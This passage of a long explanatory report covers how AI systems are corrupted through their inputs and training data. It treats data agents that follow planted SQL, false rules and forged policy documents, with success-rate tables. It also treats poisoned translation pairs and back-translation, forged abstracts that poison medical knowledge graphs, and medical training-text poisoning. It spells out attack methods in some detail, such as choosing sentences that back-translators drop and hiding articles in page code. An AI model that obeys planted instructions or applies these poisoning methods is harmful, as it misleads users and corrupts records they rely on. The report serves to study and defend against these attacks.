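One equals one in every row, so every row meets the condition. The database adds up all five amounts, including the cancelled order and the refund, and the assistant reports that the paid orders come to €700 instead of €250. The table has not changed, so a comparison with last night's backup would find no difference, and the database would log an ordinary, successful query. If a reporting program saves the €700, the company's accounts will contain a false total calculated from accurate records.

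Read-only access would have stopped the model from deleting the orders, but it has no effect here because the query only reads data. Security software could recognise "1 = 1" as suspicious, but it would have much more trouble with a query that selects every order whose status is not "cancelled". That query returns €400 because it includes the refund. It is valid and contains nothing unusual, but it answers a different question from the one the user asked.

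Current products are vulnerable to this kind of falsification. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six data agents, assistants that run a series of queries and calculations and write a report. Four were open-source, and two were commercial agents from Databricks and Google's BigQuery, tested in May 2026. In many of the attacks, an outside supplier provides a file or record with false content, and an unsuspecting employee later asks a normal question. For example, a document might contain an instruction to multiply all revenue by 1.5, which would turn the wholesaler's €250 into €375. When an attack was meant to falsify a figure, the researchers counted it as a success if the reported number was within 10% of the attacker's target.

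| Planted material | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|
| SQL hidden in a table cell or column comment | 0% | 24% |
| A false fact in a data field or description | 24% | 8% |
| A false rule in a document that contradicts the database | 80% | 84% |
| A forged policy document that looks newer or more complete | 80% | 88% |

Each percentage comes from only 25 attempts, and the BigQuery tests gave the agent the false text directly, skipping the usual step of extracting it from a file. Even so, the gap between the rows is very large, with Databricks blocking all the hidden SQL but following the false documents in four out of five attempts. Wang and colleagues explain that the agents have no rule for choosing between sources that disagree, so they default to patterns such as favoring a written document over a column description.

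A better model solves only part of the problem. The researchers ran one open-source agent, DB-GPT, with four models. False rules in documents worked in 52% of attempts with DeepSeek-V3.2 but in only 8% to 12% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Forged policies worked in 28% to 44% of attempts across the four models, most often with Claude. Hidden SQL worked more often with Claude and GPT-5.2 (44% and 48%) than with the other two (24% each).

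### What the defences prevent

The most dependable defence is to restrict the assistant's database account, because the database enforces the limit whatever the model writes. An assistant that only answers questions should have read-only access to the tables it needs. But many assistants use one shared account with broad permissions. Wang and colleagues point out that the database then can't identify the employee asking, so it may return records that the employee has no right to see. Chafik, Ezzini and Berrada (2025), in *Enhancing security in text-to-SQL systems*, warn that strict rules can get in the way of employees who need complex queries. Read-only access also won't work for an assistant that enters orders.

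Query rewriting limits what a user can reach through a shared account. Before a query runs, software replaces the table with a version that contains only that user's rows. If Alder asks for the total of its paid orders, the answer should be €120. With the always-true condition, the rewritten query returns €420 because it also counts Alder's cancelled order. The rewriting protects Birch's and Cedar's data, but Alder still gets the wrong total. For the manager, who is entitled to see every row, the rewriting filters out nothing.

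A parser can break each query into its parts and compare them with a list of permitted operations. The simplest version allows only SELECT. A stricter one can also reject second commands, functions that make the database wait, and conditions that are always true. A list of permitted operations is safer than a list of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can't get past it just by rewording the query. Lin and colleagues recommend flagging suspicious fragments, such as comment marks and "OR 1 = 1", for review, but in their own experiments, attacks that replaced "1 = 1" with other statements that are always true still worked in about half of the attempts. One such statement joined two halves of a table's name and compared the result with the full name.

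Classifiers are models that label a question, query or result as safe or malicious. Chafik and colleagues built a dataset of about 10,500 questions with matching queries, roughly half of them malicious, and used 8,000 of these examples to train one classifier for questions and one for queries. To catch planted instructions, Pedro and colleagues used a second language model to inspect query results before the assistant reads them.

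| Check | Share of malicious test cases detected | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Question classifier | 99.4% | 10.6 milliseconds |
| Query classifier | 99.6% | 11.7 milliseconds |
| Second model that reads the results | 99.55% of 1,120 | 0.43 seconds |

These rates are probably higher than a company would see in use, because Chafik's team generated most of the malicious examples from a small set of templates, which made the test cases closely resemble the training cases. The figure for the second model covers only malicious prompts, so it doesn't show how often the model would block a harmless result.

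A test with a backdoored model suggests that a classifier should check the queries a model writes as well as the questions it receives. Chafik and colleagues asked the model 300 questions that contained a trigger. The question classifier flagged only 16, because the questions looked normal. The query classifier flagged all 300 resulting queries. However, the complete system, in which another language model decides when to call each check, rejected 290. The coordinating model may sometimes have skipped a check. Ordinary program code that always runs both checks would avoid that risk. The complete system took about 3.5 seconds per question, nearly all of it spent on the language models.

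These checks all test for dangerous queries, but none compares the query with what the user wanted to know, so the €400 query would pass them all.

A person can make that comparison. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that users review queries in critical areas such as finance and healthcare. But companies buy these assistants for employees who cannot read SQL, and they will probably approve whatever appears. The assistant could help by showing the selection in plain words with the number of rows, such as "all orders except cancelled ones: 4". The manager, who knows that only three customers have paid, could then see at once that something was wrong. With five million orders, the error would be much harder to spot. Human approval is also slow, so it is better suited to commands that change data than to the hundreds of questions a company may ask every day.

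Backups let the wholesaler restore a table after an attacker has deleted or altered it, if somebody notices before the last good copy expires. They don't help with the €700, because the orders were always correct and the false figure is in a report. The survey also recommends keeping audit logs. If the log stores each answer with the query that produced it, the wholesaler can search for the faulty condition, run the corrected queries and replace the wrong totals. The log also needs to record which files the assistant read, in case a planted document falsified an answer.

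## Mistranslations planted through web pages

A translation model can produce false data from a clean sentence if someone has tampered with its training text. These models learn from millions of sentence pairs, each a sentence in one language and its translation in another. Developers collect many of the pairs from bilingual websites, where almost anyone can publish. An outsider can therefore teach a model a wrong translation without touching the model or altering the user's text, as attacks with look-alike letters do. The mistranslation could reach many people. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, an article on the Swedish business news site Realtid, puts Google Translate's output at about a trillion words a month.

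### How a planted pair gets past the miner

A parallel data miner is a program that turns websites into pairs of translated sentences. It downloads pages, works out which ones are translations of each other, and matches up their sentences. It then scores each match and discards duplicates and pairs with low scores. Developers built the scoring step to remove garbled text and mismatched sentences, and it does not check for malicious text.

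Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, tested whether false sentence pairs would get through mining and filtering. They took German–English pairs containing "help refugees" and changed that phrase to "stop refugees" in the English, leaving the rest of each sentence a good translation. They put the pairs into downloaded copies of 48 bilingual news articles from the UN refugee agency, then ran Bitextor, the miner behind one of the largest public collections of sentence pairs, with a strict filter. For comparison, they did the same with the unaltered pairs.

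| Length of the English sentence | Planted pairs that passed | Clean pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 3–10 words | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| 20–30 words | 47.9% | 55.5% |
| 50–97 words | 17.3% | 23.6% |
| Average | 35.2% | 42.3% |

The false word made little difference, since the miner also threw away more than half of the clean pairs. The researchers assumed, without testing it, that a crawler would find the pages. They consider this realistic because Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, often includes blogs.

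### From 32 pairs to a false translation

The researchers then trained German-to-English models on about 200,000 sentence pairs from transcripts of talks. With 32 planted pairs added (0.016% of the total), the attack succeeded at least 65% of the time. In one German sentence, EU money to help refugees became money to stop them. A program that sorts aid spending by purpose from the English text would file that payment under border control. The model still translated "help" and "refugees" correctly when they appeared separately, so a few trial sentences would probably not expose the fault.

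The training data in this experiment contained no correct translations of the attacked phrase, which made the attack easier. A second experiment was closer to commercial practice. Xu's team rebuilt the system that won the German-to-English part of a 2019 translation competition, using 29.6 million sentence pairs, and tried to make it translate "immigrants" as "illegal immigrants". This time the training data also included 6,356 pairs with the correct translation.

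| Planted pairs | Share of all pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.002% | 0.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.003% | 15.6% |
| 2,048 | 0.007% | 53.0% |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 87.3% |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 96.4% |

The poisoning hardly changed general translation quality as measured by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. The clean model scored 40.7 and the poisoned ones between 40.4 and 40.8. In the smaller experiment, planted pairs raised the score for sentences about immigrants, because the pairs were good examples on that subject apart from one word. A developer who judges websites by whether their text improves the model might trust the attacker's site more.

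### Collisions between right and wrong translations

Xu and colleagues call it a "collision" when training data contains both the correct and the false translation of a phrase. The model then learns two competing translations, and the outcome depends on how many examples of each are in the data. When the data included 16 correct translations of "immigrants", the attacker needed about twice as many planted pairs to reach an 80% success rate as when it included none. When correct examples far outnumbered planted ones, the attack almost never worked.

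A rare phrase is easier to corrupt than a common one. The name of a new politician or a small company may appear in only a handful of sentence pairs, so a few dozen false pairs can outnumber the real ones.

The attack's success also depends on the number of pairs, not just the ratio of planted to correct ones. With equal numbers of correct and planted pairs, the attack worked better at 1,024 of each than at 16 of each. A low poisoning rate is therefore little reassurance if there are many planted pairs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) makes a related point about large language models.

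Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller or more specialised dataset. When the first dataset was poisoned and the second was clean, the false translation appeared in at most 3% of attempts, averaged over attacks of different sizes. When the second dataset contained 16 or more correct examples, the correct translation became dominant. With four or fewer, the model could no longer translate "immigrants" properly, apparently because the later training had erased both the correct and the false translations.

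This is more encouraging than the text-to-SQL experiments, in which backdoors survived further training on clean data. But the second dataset here was nearly twice as large as the first, and briefly fine-tuning a huge model would probably erase less. Attackers can also use fine-tuning to override what a model learned earlier. The researchers fine-tuned the competition winner, which had originally been trained on clean data, on a dataset with 32 planted pairs, and it then gave the false translation nearly 80% of the time. A developer with limited time should therefore start by checking the dataset used last in training.

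### Planted sentences in a single language

An attacker doesn't necessarily need a bilingual website, because developers who are short of sentence pairs often make more by back-translation. To train a German-to-English model, they collect ordinary English text, have another model translate it into German, and pair each German sentence with the English original.

Suppose someone publishes the sentence "Tarn Foods sells mouldy oat bars" and a model translates it into German. If the translation includes the word for "mouldy", the pair is accurate and does no harm. But translation models sometimes drop a word. If they drop "mouldy", the German sentence means only that the company sells oat bars, and the pair teaches the new model to add "mouldy" when it translates that sentence into English.

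Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, using the phrase "dopey Albert Einstein". Their larger experiment used 5 million sentence pairs and 5 million English sentences. They added 1,024 planted sentences to the English text, about 0.02% of it. When they chose these sentences without regard to back-translation, the attack worked 0.7% of the time. When they chose sentences from which the back-translator had dropped "dopey", it worked far more often, and still succeeded in 43% of attempts after a defence that repeated the clean pairs eight times in training.

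Collisions mattered here too. In a smaller dataset, where "earth" and "flat" were both common, unselected sentences turned "earth" into "flat earth" only 2.6% of the time, compared with 40.1% for selected sentences. An attacker could select sentences without access to the victim's back-translator, because Google Translate worked nearly as well.

### From one pair of languages to another

Many translation models cover several languages with one vocabulary and one set of internal values, so a language with little digital text benefits from what the model learns from languages with more. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed that errors can spread the same way. They planted 1,024 false translation pairs in the Malay–Javanese part of a collection of 98.8 million pairs in six languages, then tested translation from Indonesian to English.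 Malay and Indonesian share many words, so a false translation learned for a Malay word can carry over to Indonesian.

The researchers tried three kinds of planted pair and two filters. One filter checks whether a sentence is in the right language, and the other compares the meanings of the two sentences in a pair. Each filter removed the lowest-scoring 20% of the data.

| Planted material | Success in Indonesian–English | Left after language filter | Left after meaning filter |
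|---|---|---|---|
| Words added to Malay–Javanese pairs | 13.8% | 76% | 91% |
| A word replaced in Malay–Javanese pairs | 13.3% | 99.9% | 97% |
| Indonesian–English pairs placed among the Malay–Javanese ones | 19.9% | 51% | 99.99% |

A filter that picked pairs at random would have left 80% of the planted ones, so most of these results are worse than chance. The paper's headline figure of about 20% comes from the third method, which is the easiest to notice. The language filter removed half of that method's pairs, and the method lowered the BLEU score for Malay–Javanese from 16.0 to 11.2. About 13% is a fairer estimate for an attack that goes unnoticed.

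The spread also has limits. Planting more pairs raised the success rate in Malay–Javanese but not in Indonesian–English. When the team planted Tamil words, which have their own script, the attack mostly affected translation out of Tamil and had no effect on translation from English to Indonesian. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Malay–Javanese is only a stand-in for a truly low-resource language pair, and that large systems may cover hundreds of languages.

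### Translation by large language models

These three studies attacked models built only for translation, but many people now use general chatbots instead. There is less evidence on chatbots, and it is mixed. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoors planted through English or Chinese examples mostly failed in other languages. It also cites an earlier result for GPT-4o in which poisoning data in one or two languages affected more than ten others, usually with success rates above 90%. These results concern backdoors in general, not planted mistranslations.

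In the closest test, reported in *OPBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to slant translated reviews for or against a chosen product. In a parallel test on coding assistants, inspectors who saw the model's reasoning could recognise the hidden aim only by comparing several outputs. The researchers trained the models themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that an outsider could produce the same slant through web pages.

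Prompt injection can also stop a chatbot from translating a text correctly, which is the subject of *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (2024).

None of this work repeats Xu's experiment on a current chatbot, and the 2021 percentages do not apply to current chatbots. Better models could be harder to mislead because they have seen more correct examples of most phrases. But the most accurate of the three model designs Xu and colleagues compared was also the easiest to poison, perhaps because it learned everything better, including the false pairs.

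AI translations now read so naturally that errors are much harder to spot, according to a medical translator quoted by Realtid. She saw one turn the symbol for "micro" into "milli", which would make a dose a thousand times too large.

### Mistranslations without an attacker

People can fill a reference work with false text while trying to improve it, as has happened in small editions of Wikipedia. Jacob Judah described an extreme case in MIT Technology Review in September 2025. When Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition, he found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of it, often with machine translation. He deleted most of the articles and later asked Wikipedia to close the edition, and its language committee agreed. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated to Judah that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

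Few people are available to correct such pages. In May 2026, the Gujarati edition had about 30,800 articles, 84 editors active in the past month and three administrators, according to *Small wikis in the age of AI* (2026), a post on the Wikimedia blog Diff.

Larger editions have problems too, but they have people to deal with them. In spring 2026, English Wikipedia's editors restricted translators paid by the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that uses chatbots to draft translated articles. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that one editor checked the first few translations on a list and found that sources had been swapped and unsourced sentences added. A draft about a French noble family cited a book page that did not mention the family. Under the new rules, a translator with four warnings within six months is blocked after one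 more unverifiable passage, and editors may delete that person's work.

In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) examined every Wikipedia edition except English. They removed text in the wrong script, along with duplicate and near-duplicate articles, which eliminated 29% of the articles and 12% of the characters. In Cebuano, a Philippine language whose edition is mostly the work of one bot, near-duplicates made up 80% of the articles.

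An edition's size was a poor guide to its quality. More than a hundred editions in languages with very little digital text ranked in the best of four groups, which Tatariya and colleagues take as a sign of dedicated moderators. Their audit does not measure mistranslation, so an article that is fluent and original but wrong passes all three filters. They say that machine-translated text is hard to identify without human judges.

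### How much of the feedback loop researchers have measured

Bad translations could in principle lead to more bad translations. If a model translates poorly into a small language and someone publishes the result on Wikipedia, a developer who downloads the encyclopedia as training text will train the next model on those mistakes. Attackers can use the same route deliberately.

Researchers have evidence for separate steps of this process. Developers train models on Wikipedia, which is one of the few public sources of text in some languages. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) tested small models trained on English text machine-translated from 24 languages. Training on this text made the models worse at predicting text by native writers and at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. English is an easy language for machine translation, so the harm may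 be greater in smaller languages. But according to the paper, adding translated text can improve models for languages that have little other text.

Evidence from finished products is weaker. Diff's *The First Step Toward Ethical AI Edit* (2026) describes a workshop in Taiwan where speakers of Seediq, an indigenous language, asked the chatbot Grok to consult the Seediq Wikipedia and translate a paragraph from Chinese. The translation was mostly understandable but mixed features of several dialects. The organisers could not tell whether the encyclopedia, the chatbot or their request had caused the mixing.

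The loop could also distort the tests that would reveal it. Some standard translation tests use sentences from Wikipedia, with human translations as the reference answers. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced those answers with translations by GPT-4o-mini and rescored several translation models. Most scores rose, and two models swapped ranks in French. The simulation used machine translations for every answer, whereas the paper estimates from word frequencies that language models had influenced about 1% of the text in some categories of the real English Wikipedia.

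No study described here follows a mistranslation from a model into Wikipedia and then into a later model, so it is an inference that this cycle makes translation into Greenlandic or Yoruba steadily worse. The inference is more plausible for languages in which Wikipedia makes up much of the available text than for German, where a few thousand bad articles would be outnumbered by millions of good pages.

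### Filters, trusted pairs and speakers

In tests by Tatariya and colleagues, models trained on the encyclopedias after duplicates and text in the wrong script were filtered out generally did as well as models trained on the full versions, or better. But such filters cannot catch a false sentence pair that is correct except for one word. A stricter filter could check whether every word has a counterpart in the other sentence, which would expose "stop" where the German has "help". It would probably also discard good translations that are not literal, and the software it needs hardly exists for many small languages.

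Trusted pairs counter planted ones that contain the same phrase, so a developer can add checked translations of phrases that attackers are likely to choose, such as the names of politicians, companies and medicines. This protects only the phrases on the list. A broader method is to repeat all the trusted pairs during training, so that they count for more than text from unknown sources. In the experiments with "dopey Albert Einstein", this weakened the attack without stopping it and lowered translation quality by more than 2 BLEU points, from about 23. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch in subject matter between the trusted pairs, which came from talks, and the test, which used news. Trusted pairs on the right subject might reduce quality less, but someone has to produce and check them.

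People who speak the language can catch errors of meaning that software misses, provided they see the affected sentences. In the 2024 study, a native speaker rated 50 translations in each of two languages and gave the clean and poisoned models almost the same marks. In Indonesian, the clean model scored 7.4 out of 10 for accuracy and the poisoned one scored 7.1. A random sample will seldom include the attacked phrase, so reviewers should also get sentences with sensitive names and terms.

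Human review takes a lot of time. Diff's *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), written by the founder of the Open Knowledge Association, reports that 119 articles took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours each. Translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text, and 5% to 6% of the errors had altered the meaning. If the 84 active Gujarati editors divided the existing articles among themselves and spent only one hour on each, every editor would need about 370 hours.

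Checking translations before publication is more manageable. Wikipedia's translation tool drafts an article by machine, and an editor decides whether to publish it. In the Indian-language editions, editors delete these articles less often than articles written from scratch. That is a good sign but doesn't prove the translations are accurate, because an edition with few editors may also fail to delete bad articles.

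A developer who discovers a planted mistranslation can train the model further on correct translations of the phrase, but anyone who has stored the false translations still has to retranslate the original sentences.

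## False papers in medical knowledge graphs and training text

Nobody can read all the medical literature, so researchers use software to extract facts from papers into knowledge graphs. Language models are trained on the same papers, so a forged paper can corrupt both the graphs and the models. As with planted translation pairs, the attacker only has to publish the text where the software will collect it.

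### From an abstract to a ranked list of drugs

In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues attacked a typical process for extracting facts from abstracts. Software first marks the names of drugs, genes and diseases in each abstract. It then analyses the grammar of each sentence to find the shortest chain of words between two names. In the invented example "Avelin blocks K1", where Avelin is a drug and K1 is a gene, the chain is the verb "blocks". A prepared list classifies that verb as inhibition, so the graph gains the fact (Avelin, inhibits, K1). If papers disagree about how two things are related, the graph keeps the relation that most of them report. A forger can avoid being outnumbered by choosing two names that no real paper has connected.

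The graph can then be used to suggest treatments. Suppose an invented disease, marl fever, involves the genes K1 and K2. A simple ranking might give a drug three points if a paper reports that it treats the disease, and one point for each of those genes it acts on.

| Drug | Acts on | True graph | Forged: "Corvane treats marl fever" | Forged: "K3 plays a part in marl fever" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
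| Avelin | K1, K2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Borex | K2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corvane | K3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The first forgery moves Corvane from last place to first. The second only brings Corvane level with Borex, but is harder to notice because it doesn't mention Corvane.

Real systems learn a list of numbers for every drug, disease and relation. DistMult, one of three ranking methods in the study, multiplies the three numbers at each position and adds the products. If the numbers are (2, 1) for a drug, (1, 0.5) for "treats" and (3, 2) for a disease, the score is 2 × 1 × 3 + 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 7. Training adjusts the numbers until relations in the graph score higher than random combinations. A false relation between a drug and a disease therefore raises the drug's score for that disease, and it can also shift the scores of neighbouring drugs and diseases.

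### One forged abstract among 3.8 million

The researchers built a graph of 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes from 3,818,528 papers. They first tested how adding one false relation directly to the graph changed a drug's ranking for a target disease. The share of promoted drugs in the top ten rose from 1.9% to 64.3%, and 48.2% ranked first.

An outsider usually can't edit a graph, so they have to put the false relation in a paper. Researchers took real abstracts and replaced the drug and disease with one of 2,000 pairs that had no connection in the graph. Four extraction programs each picked up the false relation in at least 30% of cases. After the researchers replaced 60% of the words at random, each program still picked it up in at least 20% of cases, although the text no longer read like human writing.

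Scorpius, the team's attack system, writes more convincing abstracts. It first chooses a relation to fake by weighing how much each candidate would help the drug against how suspicious it would look. The chosen relation may be indirect, like the claim about K3. Scorpius then takes a real sentence that expresses the same kind of relation, swaps in the new names and has ChatGPT write an abstract around it. A biomedical language model rewrites the abstract so that it sounds more natural and less like ChatGPT's work but still contains the words that the extraction software needs.

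In tests by Yang and colleagues, a single false abstract moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. The figure is the same in the published article and the November 2023 preprint. The researchers tested 400 pairs, combining each of the 80 drugs that appear most often in the literature with five random diseases. Common drugs were harder to promote than rare or new ones. Raising a drug's importance for all diseases at once with a single abstract was much more difficult.

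The team added the abstracts to its own copy of the database and did not try to publish them. A real attacker would need to get one into a journal or, more easily, onto a preprint server, which posts papers before peer review.

The article does not tie the 71.3% to a particular filter strength, and the filters made a large difference. The main filter removed suspicious relations from the graph. The attack worked well against its low and medium settings. The strict setting weakened the attack but also deleted many true relations and made the rankings worse. A second filter used GPT-4 to judge the papers themselves, and 78.2% of the forged papers passed even its strict version. Human evaluators also found the forgeries hard to tell from human-written abstracts. A current model might catch more forgeries than GPT-4 did, though it could probably also write better ones.

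A graph built from peer-reviewed articles resisted the attack better than one of the same size built from bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology. Large graphs with many kinds of entries resisted better than small ones, but even a graph with 120,000 entries was vulnerable when protected by the weakest filter.

Drug companies use graphs like these to choose compounds to study. According to Yang and colleagues, MindRank used one called PharmKG in its work on a drug candidate, MRANK-106. Laboratory tests would probably expose a useless drug before patients received it, but a company would already have wasted time and money on it.

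### Medical falsehoods in training text

False medical articles can also affect language models trained on them, even without a knowledge graph. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested this on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. Most of the Pile's medical content comes from PubMed and PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's databases of abstracts and full-text articles, but a considerable part comes from ordinary web pages. NYU Langone, the team's hospital, describes how an attacker could hide a false article in a page's code, where a crawler would collect it but visitors would not see it.

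The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write the articles, which cost less than $100 for 50,000 articles averaging 600 tokens each. They then trained their own models and replaced some of the training text with these articles. The smaller models had 1.3 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) and learned from 31.4 billion tokens, of which 0.5% or 1% were false. The larger ones had 4 billion parameters and learned from 104.7 billion tokens. The team attacked only these models, which are tiny compared with today's chatbots, although NYU Langone's page gives the impression that it poisoned GPT-4 and Llama 2.

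People judged harm by reading hundreds of passages in which clean and poisoned models continued a short opening, such as the name of a treatment followed by "risks". The smallest share of false text that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001% of the tokens, or about one million. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper's finding that, for vaccines, 2,000 false articles increased harmful content by 4.8%. At the team's price, 2,000 articles would cost less than $4. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* notes that the study did not find a level below which poisoning is harmless.

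The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on standard tests such as MedQA, which takes its questions from medical licensing exams. Few questions in such a test concern the subject of any one attack, and the model has to choose an answer rather than write advice. Small models also tend to score low on medical exams, so their scores have little room to drop.

Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies on models they had poisoned. They instructed a model to follow evidence-based medicine and avoid harmful answers, added the most relevant of 23.5 million PubMed abstracts to its prompt, and further trained a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical question-answer pairs. None significantly reduced the harm. However, the models had not been trained to follow instructions or use supplied documents, so the first two remedies might work better on finished chatbots.

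Attackers can still corrupt a model that was trained on clean text. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes how researchers planted false biomedical facts in a model by altering 1.1% of its weights. They tested 1,025 of these facts, and the model's performance on other biomedical tasks stayed the same. Unlike Alber's attack, which anyone with a website can attempt, this one requires access to the model.

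### A knowledge graph as a fact-checker

Alber's team had more success with a program that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph. GPT-4 breaks each answer into three-part facts, and software searches the graph for the closest match to each. The software treats a fact as true if the graph contains that relation and as potentially harmful if it does not. It handles negative statements separately because it might otherwise match the claim that aspirin does not treat a certain kind of stroke with the claim that it does.

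The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. It classified 78.1% of all passages correctly. These figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. Harmful answers are probably much rarer in a working chatbot. If 50 in every 1,000 answers were harmful, the check would catch about 46 of them but also flag more than 500 harmless answers.

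Many of these false alarms probably concern true facts missing from the graph, a reduced copy with 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relations. The researchers also tried the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which combines more than 200 expert-compiled medical vocabularies and knowledge graphs. Checking against the UMLS caught 94.5% of harmful passages, but mainly because it flagged nearly everything. It confirmed only about 11% of the true relations in the test, and the UMLS had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it.

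The graph that worked better, BIOS, is also the kind that Scorpius can corrupt. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) built it entirely by machine learning from PubMed abstracts and PubMed Central articles, because they thought experts could no longer keep up with demand. If someone publishes the false claim that Corvane treats marl fever on many websites and in one journal article, a chatbot may learn it from the websites and an extraction program may copy it from the article into the graph. The chatbot's answer would then match the graph and pass the check, although both claims came from the same forger. Neither team tested this combination.

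The check still makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to get a falsehood into the literature that the graph's software reads, as well as onto a website. An old copy of the graph gives further protection, since the 2022 version of BIOS cannot contain claims from a paper forged in 2026. But it also lacks any treatment discovered since, so the check would flag true statements about new drugs.

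### An invented disease in PubMed Central

Alber's team classed PubMed Central as a stable source, protected from false uploads by the National Library of Medicine's oversight. An experiment in Sweden showed that false information can still enter it. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, a discolouration around the eyes supposedly caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they described it in two blog posts and two preprints.

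The preprints were full of jokes. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that the text admitted the study was made up and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. But the abstract of one preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), reads like a normal report of a trial with 50 participants. Software that processes only abstracts, such as the system that Scorpius attacked, would miss the jokes in the main text.

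Human readers also missed them. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. One sentence calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, connects it with blue light and cites the preprint. The sentence names a disease and its supposed cause, which is the kind of statement extraction software looks for. The paper appeared in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal, and entered PubMed Central. Cureus retracted it in March 2026, 16 months after publication, and the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* in April. A graph built from PubMed Central before the retraction could have picked up the false disease, though there is no report that one did.

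Several chatbots repeated the false claim that bixonimania exists. Smithsonian reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it a relatively rare condition and Google's Gemini said that blue light caused it. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested common problems such as allergies, then suggested bixonimania after ruling those out. She designed the test to show how false text gets into training data, but the first answers came within weeks of the first posts, which would be very fast for a company to collect text and train a new model. She notes that chatbots also search the web, and that is a likelier explanation for the early answers.

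Fabricated papers also pass peer review. In August 2025, the journal Medicine retracted a case report about a healthy man whose heart was in his abdomen, after critics noticed that the images seemed to come from a 2015 April Fools' paper about "tin man syndrome". One author later admitted to Retraction Watch (2025) that the case was fake. The journal also retracted five other papers by overlapping groups of authors, which he continued to defend. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* reports that no other paper had cited any of the six. This suggests that they had little influence on researchers, but extraction software can copy a claim from an uncited paper.

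### Graphs that are harder to poison

The most direct protection is to have experts choose the facts. Experts can also be fooled, but they read a paper before they add its claims. Graphs built this way cover fewer facts, as the poor results with the UMLS show, so many projects combine expert selection with automatic extraction. *Explainable Biomedical Hypothesis Generation via Retrieval Augmented Generation enabled Large Language Models* (2024) uses a graph called Know2BIO, which draws on established databases such as DrugBank and adds relations that software has extracted from text. If a graph labels the two kinds of relations separately, a fact-checking program could use only the expert-reviewed ones, while a researcher looking for new ideas could use both.

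A graph's owner could also require at least two independent papers for each relation. This would keep out the claim about Corvane, but would delay adding real discoveries, and a determined forger could write a second paper. To judge independence, the owner needs to know who wrote the papers. For *Building a PubMed knowledge graph*, Xu, Kim and colleagues extracted data from 29 million abstracts and worked out who wrote which papers. With such records, the owner could notice when all the support for a drug comes from one group.

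Recording where facts came from also helps with repairs. *Applying BioBERT to Extract Germline Gene-Disease Associations for Building a Knowledge Graph* (2023) describes a graph of 46,747 facts that stores information about genes and diseases with the PubMed number of the source paper. Maintainers can use the number to find facts that depend on a retracted paper, but a forged paper remains a problem until somebody exposes it.

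Computer security teams build knowledge graphs from reports about software flaws and attacks, and an attacker can write false reports. Ranade and colleagues (2021) used GPT-2, an early language model, to generate fake reports and then poisoned an extraction system with them, according to the survey *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023). Accepting only official databases would leave teams waiting for some warnings, because news of a flaw often appears elsewhere first. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) points this out and proposes a program that assesses the credibility of new information before it enters the graph.

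In *KGV*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) automate this assessment with a language model and a knowledge graph. Their system outperformed earlier fact-checking methods on a new set of test reports. However, it shares a weakness with Alber's check, because a forged report already in the reference graph could make the next one look credible.

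## Planted documents in web-scale training data

Medical papers are only a small part of a large language model's training data. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a corpus, a collection of text that can run to trillions of tokens. Developers take most of this text from the open web. In post-training, they use much smaller sets of examples to turn the model into a chatbot that answers questions and refuses dangerous requests. Companies usually keep these examples private and check them. Outsiders have a much better chance of planting text in the pretraining corpus, because nobody can read all of it.

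### From web pages to a corpus

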